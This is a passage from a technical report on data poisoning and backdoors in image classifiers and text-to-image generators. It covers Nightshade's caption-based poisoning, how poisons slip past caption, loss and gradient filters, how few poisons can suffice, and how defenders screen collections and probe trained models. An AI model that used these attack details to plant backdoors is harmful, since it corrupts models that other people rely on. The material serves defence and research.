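where x is the dog picture, a is a picture of a cat, F gives the feature vector and p limits the visible change. This is a feature collision with a caption in place of a label. The caption still says "dog", so a generator trained on many such pictures learns to draw cats when someone asks for a dog.

A huge collection offers little protection against an attack on one word, because the number of poisons needed depends mainly on how many clean images relate to that word. For "dog", these are pictures of dogs and similar animals. Shan and colleagues examined a collection of 600 million image-caption pairs and found that over 92% of nouns each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. On average, an attack on one word needed only 2% as many poisons as there were clean images related to it.

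Shan and colleagues added poisoned pictures to the 100,000 new pictures used to update existing generators. About 100 poisoned pictures were enough to disrupt one word, and 200 gave a success rate above 84%. An attack succeeded if a classifier didn't recognise the requested subject in the generated picture, which also happens up to 8% of the time with a clean model. Poisoning 250 words with 100 pictures each damaged the generator's output in general. That took 25,000 poisoned pictures, which would be a fifth of the training data if they were added to the same 100,000 clean pictures.

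They say the altered pictures look identical to the originals. Their study of 185 people doesn't test this, since participants judged whether the generators' output matched the prompt. LPIPS is a reasonable limit, but as described earlier, it predicts only moderately well what people notice. The Phoblographer, a photography magazine, also notes that users can choose the intensity and that higher settings may leave visible changes.

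### Why ordinary filters missed it

Giving cat pictures captions about dogs is a cruder attack than Nightshade and is easy to detect. Shan and colleagues caught 89% of such poisons with a model that scores how well a caption fits its picture, while flagging 10% of clean pairs. At the same false positive rate, they caught only 47% of Nightshade pictures, and removing the flagged ones lowered the attack's success rate by less than four percentage points.

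The researchers explain that the scoring model and the generator have different image networks. The alteration makes a dog look like a cat to the generator's network, but the image still looks like a dog to the scoring model, so it matches its caption. Rewriting every caption with an automatic captioning program failed for much the same reason, because the program usually wrote "dog" again.

Removing pictures with a high training loss also caught 47%, and searching for unusual gradients caught less than 32%, both with a false positive rate of about 10%. Shan and colleagues report a precision of 73% for the loss filter and 63% for the caption filter, but these figures require at least a quarter of the test pictures to be poisoned. With 300 poisoned pictures among 100,000 clean ones, precision would be about 1.4%.

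Counting words didn't help detect the poisons either. Adding 300 poisons usually changed a word's frequency by less than 30%, and nearly a fifth of words varied by more than that between two random samples of clean data.

### LightShed

Nightshade is free to download, so defenders can produce an unlimited supply of pictures with and without the poison, which most attackers don't make possible. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such pictures to train a detector that caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. It can also remove the alteration, and they report that one model can recognise several protection tools.

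Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain how it works:

1. A network learns to ignore the content of a picture and reconstruct only the added pattern, δ̂.
2. The program computes the entropy of δ̂, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the pattern's values at level i. A blank pattern has an entropy of zero.
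3. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program flags the picture.
4. It subtracts δ̂ from the picture to get a cleaned version.

Martin and colleagues found that the patterns are regular and closely follow the picture's content, which may be why a trained network detects them when people don't. Using two tools on one picture made the alteration easier to detect. This is awkward for artists because TechSpot's *Nightshade, a free tool to poison AI data scraping, is now available* describes Nightshade as working together with Glaze, a tool against imitation of an artist's style. The same university team makes both.

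LightShed's result is much better than any general filter's, but it applies to known tools, and an attacker who keeps a tool private gives the defender no examples to learn from. Flagging no clean pictures in a test also means less at web scale, because a false positive rate of 0.01% could easily go unnoticed among a few thousand pictures but would produce about 40,000 false alarms in LAION-400M.

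A developer may not need to detect images with protective alterations. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can defeat these alterations, and warns that better models may make this easier.

### What artists and developers want

Artists have few other ways to keep developers from training on their work. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell scraping programs to stay away, but nothing forces developers to comply. Fast Company Middle East notes that this file can also hide an artist's work from search engines, and many artists depend on being visible online. UChicago News describes the grievance that image generators wouldn't work without artists' pictures, yet the artists aren't paid and many are losing their livelihoods. Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a way to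 deter developers from ignoring opt-outs.

Stability AI is contesting a copyright claim by the picture agency Getty Images and calls the case an "overt threat" to the generative AI industry, according to the University of Cambridge. Some developers have made concessions. Shan and colleagues note that larger companies have promised to respect robots.txt, and according to the LightShed project page, OpenAI blocks some requests for the styles of living artists. Developers can object that Nightshade damages a model for all its users, most of whom had no part in collecting the pictures.

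Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade would succeed even if developers could detect it, because they would leave the pictures out. LightShed weakens this argument, since developers could use it to clean the pictures and train on them anyway. LightShed's designers say they want to help artists by exposing the weakness so that others can build stronger tools, and they share the code only on request and for research. For a curator, a Nightshade picture is usually a sign that its owner objects to training, so leaving it out protects the model and respects the owner's wishes.

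## Deciding what to remove and checking the result

Different checks on the same collection usually flag only partly overlapping sets of suspicious images. The defender has to decide which images to delete before training, then check whether the trained model still has a backdoor.

### A collection of 50,000 images with 100 poisons

Suppose a collection holds 50,000 photographs in ten equal classes, and an attacker has poisoned 100 of them, all labelled "bird". Reviewers look at every picture and make mistakes at the rates Zeng and colleagues measured for professional labellers. They wrongly flag about 4,556 of the 49,900 clean images. If the poisons are flipped labels, they catch about 92, so about 2% of the flagged images are poisoned. If the poisons are clean-label, they catch at most 14, so at most 0.3% of the flagged images are poisoned. The review takes about 46 hours.

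These figures apply rates from a small study to a much larger task. Only one image in 500 is poisoned here, compared with one in ten in the study, and reviewers who almost never see a poisoned image may stop expecting one.

Ranking the images automatically cuts the reviewer's workload. In the loss-ranking test described earlier, the 300 most suspicious images out of 50,000 included about 20 of the 100 dirty-label poisons. A reviewer who checked only those 300 would flag about 18 poisons and 26 clean images, a precision of 41%. False alarms would probably be more common in practice, because high-loss clean images tend to look odd.

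The defender could also run a feature filter such as SPECTRE. Suppose it does as well as it did against older backdoors in the tests by Qi and colleagues, so that it misses about 4 of 100 dirty-label poisons and none of the label-consistent ones, and that the defender guesses the number of poisons correctly. Under the usual rule of removing 1.5 times the assumed number, it flags 150 images. The table compares five procedures:

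| Procedure | Images a person views | Clean images removed | Dirty-label poisons left | Clean-label poisons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 50,000 | 4,556 | 11 | at least 86 |
| Review the 300 highest losses | 300 | 26 | 82 | nearly 100 |
| Delete everything the feature filter flags | 0 | 50 to 54 | 4 | 0 |
| Review what the filter flags, delete what the reviewer flags | 150 | 5 | 14 | at least 86 |
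| Review both lists | up to 450 | about 30 | 13 | at least 86 |

Letting the reviewer overrule the filter saves about 50 clean images but returns nearly all the clean-label poisons to the training set. It is better to show the reviewer all 150 flagged images together and ask whether they have anything in common. If many share a pattern, the defender should delete the whole group, including the images that look fine. Even if the reviewer finds nothing, deleting the group removes only 3% of one class.

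The example overstates how well the filter works, since in the same tests SPECTRE missed nearly all the poisons designed to avoid such filters. Against an attack like that, in which most poisons have wrong labels, the 46-hour review would remove far more poisons than any of the quicker procedures.

The feature filter should run before anyone deletes any images, because it works less well when poisons are rare. If reviewers have already removed 89 of 100 dirty-label poisons, the other 11 are about 0.2% of the class. Under the condition Tran and colleagues proved for spectral signatures, the distance that guarantees separation then rises from about 17 standard deviations to about 52. The order doesn't matter for a loss ranking that uses a classifier trained only on trusted images, because deleting suspect images doesn't change that classifier.

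### How few poisons can be enough

Whether 4, 14 or 86 remaining poisons matter depends on the attack. *Narcissus* (2022), which introduced the clean-label backdoor of that name, compares several attacks at very low poison rates. On CIFAR-10, every attack had 25 poisons among 50,000 images. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) used 30 camouflaged pictures in a collection of faces. For models trained on images and captions, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) tested rates down to 0.0005% and reports a 50% success rate at 0.01%. The table also includes the feature collision results from earlier:

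| Attack | Poisons | Training images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, last layer retrained | 1 | 1,801 | 100% |
| Feature collision with a faint overlay, all layers trained | about 50 | about 50,000 | about 60% |
| Dirty-label corner pattern | 25 | 50,000 | 88% |
| Dirty-label blended picture | 25 | 50,000 | 78% |
| Label-consistent backdoor (clean-label) | 25 | 50,000 | 3% |
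| Narcissus (clean-label), CIFAR-10 | 25 | 50,000 | 97% |
| Narcissus, faces | 3 | 12,454 | 99.9% |
| Narcissus, Tiny ImageNet | 50 | 100,000 | 86% |
| Camouflaged faces (clean-label) | 30 | 4,921 | 95% |
| Patch on image-caption pairs | 1 in 10,000 | – | 50% |

Most of these experiments tested only a few fixed numbers of poisons, so fewer might be enough. Turner and colleagues used about 75 images for a very effective dirty-label backdoor, and the later test with 25 shows that 75 was not the minimum.

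The same number of poisons can also produce very different results. When *Wicked Oddities* (2024) repeated the Narcissus attack with 25 random bird images from CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 56% of the time, rather than the original 97%. Choosing images that were hard for a separate model raised the success rate to 90%, and choosing easy ones lowered it to 13%. A defender who removes most of the poisons therefore can't assume the rest are harmless.

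In theory, one poison can be enough for a backdoor too. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear models and simple networks under certain conditions. The attacker doesn't need to see the training data, only to know rough limits on the inputs and the training settings. The proof doesn't cover large image classifiers.

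In the worked example, 86 remaining Narcissus poisons would be more than three times as many as the attack needed. Eleven remaining dirty-label poisons would be fewer than any number in the table for dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that the attack would fail. Eight remaining images with flipped labels would matter little if they were scattered at random, but could be enough if they were copies of one picture that the attacker wants misclassified.

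A camouflaged face image shows one picture at full size and a different one after the training program shrinks it, so reviewers should also see each image at the size the model uses.

A filter can catch most of the poisons and still not stop the attack. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter for image-caption data that caught 91% of the poisons from one attack. The attack still succeeded 79% of the time when only the caught poisons were removed, compared with 1.6% when all the poisons were removed.

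### Setting a threshold without knowing the poison rate

After a filter ranks the images, the defender still has to decide how many to remove. The simplest rule is to remove a fixed percentage, but it has to be large to be safe against heavy poisoning. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) put seven backdoors into CIFAR-10 at once, poisoning about 8% of the images. Their filter compares each image's loss curve with those of 250 trusted images and deletes the 40% that differ most. The average attack success rate fell to 8%, compared with an average of 64% for the other defences they tested.

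However, at least 16,000 of the 20,000 deleted images must have been clean. With only 100 poisons in the collection, the same rule would delete at least 19,900 clean images. Another filter in the same tests, based on image frequencies, discarded so much of CIFAR-10 that the retrained model did no better than guessing.

A defender can use trusted images to choose a threshold based on how many clean images it would remove. If 10 of 1,000 trusted images score above a threshold, it should flag about 1% of clean images, or roughly 500 out of 50,000. This estimate is too rough for the defender to tell whether there is any poison, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Across that range, the filter would flag between about 240 and 920 clean images, so an extra 100 poisons among the flagged images could easily go unnoticed.

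Comparing the number of flagged images across classes can be more informative. At a false positive rate of 1%, a clean class of 5,000 should have about 50 flagged images. If nine classes have between 40 and 60 and "bird" has 150, the bird class deserves a closer look. A very varied class could also have many flagged images without being poisoned, and the comparison won't help if the attacker targets every class.

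TraceGuard tries to find the cut from the collection itself. It uses a public CLIP model to look for suspicious relationships, such as a caption unlike the captions of similar pictures, or a phrase that recurs with very different pictures. From these it makes five rankings, then counts how many of them place each image-caption pair in their top 10%. It picks one of the rankings and considers removing different shares p from the top of it. For each p, it calculates c, the average count among the pairs it would remove minus the average among the rest. It then chooses the p that maximises

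p(c − 2), subject to c ≥ 1

Suppose c is 4 for the top 1% of pairs, 3.5 for the top 5% and 2.2 for the top 20%. The results are 0.02, 0.075 and 0.04, so TraceGuard would choose 5%. A smaller cut would leave out many pairs that several rankings agree on, and a larger one would include many pairs without that agreement. Finally, TraceGuard may replace this selection with another, such as all the pairs that contain an uncommon phrase found in the selection.

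Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean data. Li and colleagues also tried removing a fixed 5% of the data. On five attacks, fixed removal left attack success rates between 59% and 100%, while the adaptive version left them at 3.2% or lower.

The adaptive rule can't make up for a poor ranking, though. In tests that varied the poison rate of one attack, TraceGuard missed the poisons at all four rates tested between 0% and 5%, a range that would include many realistic attacks. It also removed between 5% and 20% of the images in collections with no poison. If no cut meets the condition on c, the rule removes the smallest share it tests, so it can't conclude that the data are clean. A defender needs a separate test of whether there is anything to remove, such as running the filter on trusted data of the same kind and comparing the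 results.

### What deletion costs

Suppose a class of 5,000 aeroplane photographs includes 100 seaplanes. A filter removes the 150 most unusual images, 60 of which are seaplanes. It has removed only 3% of the class but 60% of the training examples of seaplanes.

Overall accuracy would hardly show the damage. In a test set of 10,000 images with 20 seaplanes, ten extra mistakes on seaplanes would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points. The defender should look through the deleted images for recognisable kinds, such as seaplanes, and measure accuracy on those separately.

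Small classes also make it hard to choose how many images to remove. Removing 150 images from every class takes only 3% of a class of 5,000, but three quarters of a class of 200. Removing 3% from every class avoids this, but takes only six images from the small class, which may be fewer than the number of poisons in it. Having someone review every image makes more sense for small classes, since 200 images take only 11 minutes.

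Mixing sources can make clean data look suspicious. When no data was poisoned, TraceGuard still removed 5% to 10% of each single-source collection and 20% of a collection that combined several sources. The paper warns that removing more data from some sources than others could change what the remaining collection contains, and that removing data doesn't prove its contributor acted maliciously.

Deleting poisons can also lower accuracy on clean data. TraceGuard removed every poison from one image-caption collection, along with 4.5% of the clean data, and accuracy fell from 88% to 74%. When Li and colleagues used their knowledge of the poisons to remove them all, with the same total number of deletions, accuracy fell to 71%, so better detection would not have avoided the loss. Perhaps the poisoned pairs had also taught the model something useful.

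Setting images aside is safer than deleting them. The defender can ask the supplier where they came from, look for trusted replacements, and put back those with a convincing explanation. This is most worthwhile when the images come from a rare class or a single contributor, because mistakes there do the most harm.

### Why test accuracy is not enough

In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) showed that ordinary test accuracy is a poor indicator of backdoors. They trained 180 models, using two datasets, three types of network and four triggers. The choice of trigger greatly affected how often the attack worked but hardly affected accuracy. Accuracy was also nearly the same whether or not the validation data contained poisoned images.

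Accuracy by class can reveal some clean-label attacks. Older ones often need to poison a large share of the target class, which makes the model worse at recognising clean images of that class. But after an attack with 25 Narcissus poisons, the model recognised 94.1% of clean birds, and a model trained without poison recognised 93.6%.

If reviewers have found a likely trigger, the defender can add it to test images from other classes, both as found and in a bolder version, and measure the attack success rate. Otherwise, the defender has to search the model for a trigger.

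### Helping people find a trigger

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, developed a search that relies on human judgement. It works as follows:

1. Put a noise-removing network in front of the classifier, and make predictions by majority vote over many noisy copies of each image.
2. Alter test images until this combined system misclassifies them. The alterations tend to be smoother and easier to interpret than those for the original classifier, and they often contain blobs in the trigger's colours.
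3. Have a person crop a suspicious patch or pick out its colour.
4. Paste the patch onto other test images. If the original classifier gives most of them the same wrong label, it probably has a backdoor.

To test this, they recruited 15 people who knew some machine learning but were not familiar with backdoors, and split them into three groups of five. Participants first saw ten example classifiers with the answers, then judged 50 more. The group with the full method was right 89% of the time, and the group using it without the first step was right 68% of the time. The third group saw only maps of which parts of clean images mattered to the classifier, and was right 52% of the time, little better than chance.

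Human judgement was essential. Patches that participants made with the full method fooled poisoned classifiers 97% of the time and clean classifiers 6% of the time. Patches cropped at random from the same altered images fooled poisoned classifiers only 8% of the time.

The groups were small, and the classifiers came from the easiest round of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoored models. Sun and colleagues also say their method doesn't directly apply to triggers such as warps, blended pictures and colour filters. It is best suited to patches that a reviewer has a good chance of spotting in the training set without it.

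### Suppressing a class's ordinary features

Many automatic detectors search, for each class, for an input that the model assigns to that class with extreme confidence, and flag any class whose confidence is far above the others. MMBD measures confidence by the margin, the gap between the model's score for the class and its highest score for any other class. A class with very distinctive natural features can also have a large margin, which may cause a false alarm or hide a real backdoor.

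Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, address this by steering the search away from natural features. They use ten clean images per class to learn which features the model normally relies on for that class. For each class t, the detector then looks for an input z that maximises

g_t(z) − max over k ≠ t of g_k(z) − λC_t(z)

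where g_k(z) is the model's score for class k, C_t(z) measures how closely the features of z resemble the ordinary features of class t, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

For example, suppose the largest margin is 14 for ships and 13 for birds, and that a trigger contributes 5 of the 13. Birds don't stand out, but if the penalty completely removed the contribution of natural features, ships would drop to 0 and birds to 5, exposing the backdoor. In real networks, the two contributions don't separate so neatly.

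The table shows how often MMBD detected a backdoor in CIFAR-10 models and named the right target class, with and without the penalty:

| Attack | Poison rate | MMBD | MMBD with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 0.1% | 82% | 92% |
| WaNet's warp | 5% | 90% | 88% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 5% | 30% | 76% |
| BppAttack's colour reduction | 1% | 0% | 36% |
| Corner patch, one source class | 0.1% | 66% | 96% |
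| Corner patch, one source class, plus marked images with correct labels | 0.1% | 40% | 70% |
| WaNet's warp, one source class | 5% | 0% | 20% |

The penalty also cut the false-alarm rate on clean CIFAR-10 models from 14% to 4%. With the penalty, the rate was 14% on traffic signs and 12% on Tiny ImageNet. Each figure comes from five runs on each of only ten models, so small differences mean little.

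When Yang and colleagues tested older detectors at the lowest poison rates at which the attacks still worked well, the detectors did much worse than in their original papers. UNICORN's detection rate against a corner patch fell from a published 95% with 5% of the data poisoned to 54% with 0.1% poisoned. Screening that removes most of the poisons may therefore leave a backdoor that still works but is harder to detect in the model. The defender should also train a model on the original collection and run the detector on that.

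### An unknown class under a known label

A model can also learn unwanted behaviour without a trigger. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026), the attacker adds images of something outside the model's declared classes and gives them a known label. For example, a model with no aeroplane class might learn to classify aeroplanes as cats. On CIFAR-10, the attacked models gave new images of the hidden class the attacker's chosen label 93.4% of the time. Their accuracy on the known classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean models.

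To find a hidden class, the detector looks for an input that the model confidently assigns to a known class, even though the input's features resemble those of none of the known classes. This requires 30 clean images per known class. The detector had an AUC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on a ten-class subset of Tiny ImageNet, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Two ordinary backdoor detectors scored between 0.36 and 0.60.

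The method can also draw the input it found, using mostly smooth patterns so that a person can interpret it. Some drawings for hidden aeroplanes had cross shapes like a fuselage and wings, and some for hidden deer had antlers. A reviewer could use these drawings to decide what to look for, although they are not copies of training images.

The test was fairly easy because the attacker had mislabelled every training image of the hidden class, which had about as many images as a normal class. The test also included only ten clean models per dataset. Anyone who could see the training set would probably notice thousands of aeroplanes labelled "cat", so the detector is most useful to someone who has the model but not the data.

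### What a model check says about the data

A positive result narrows the search. If the detector flags the "bird" class, reviewers can concentrate on 5,000 images instead of 50,000, and checking those 5,000 takes under five hours. The result doesn't show which bird images are poisoned, or even that any are. The model may have learned a natural pattern that acts like a trigger, or someone may have tampered with its weights or the training code. Retraining from scratch with trusted code helps rule out tampering.

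The meaning of a detection result also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose 10% of comparable models have one, and the detector catches 76% of them with a false positive rate of 4%, as it did with label-consistent backdoors on CIFAR-10. A flagged model then has a 68% chance of having a backdoor, and a model that passes still has a 2.7% chance. If the detector catches only 36%, as with BppAttack, the chance is 50% for a flagged model and 6.9% for one that passes.

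*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that detecting and removing backdoors remains difficult, and calls the need for redundant defences a critical insight of the programme. Developers can, for example, train the model further on trusted images even if checks find no backdoor. In tests by Truong and colleagues, this greatly weakened most backdoors, though a square trigger still worked almost 20% of the time on one type of network.

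These model checks are not designed to find targeted poisoning, which leaves no trigger to recover. A defender who can guess which images an attacker would target, such as photos of a person barred from a building, can test the model on them.
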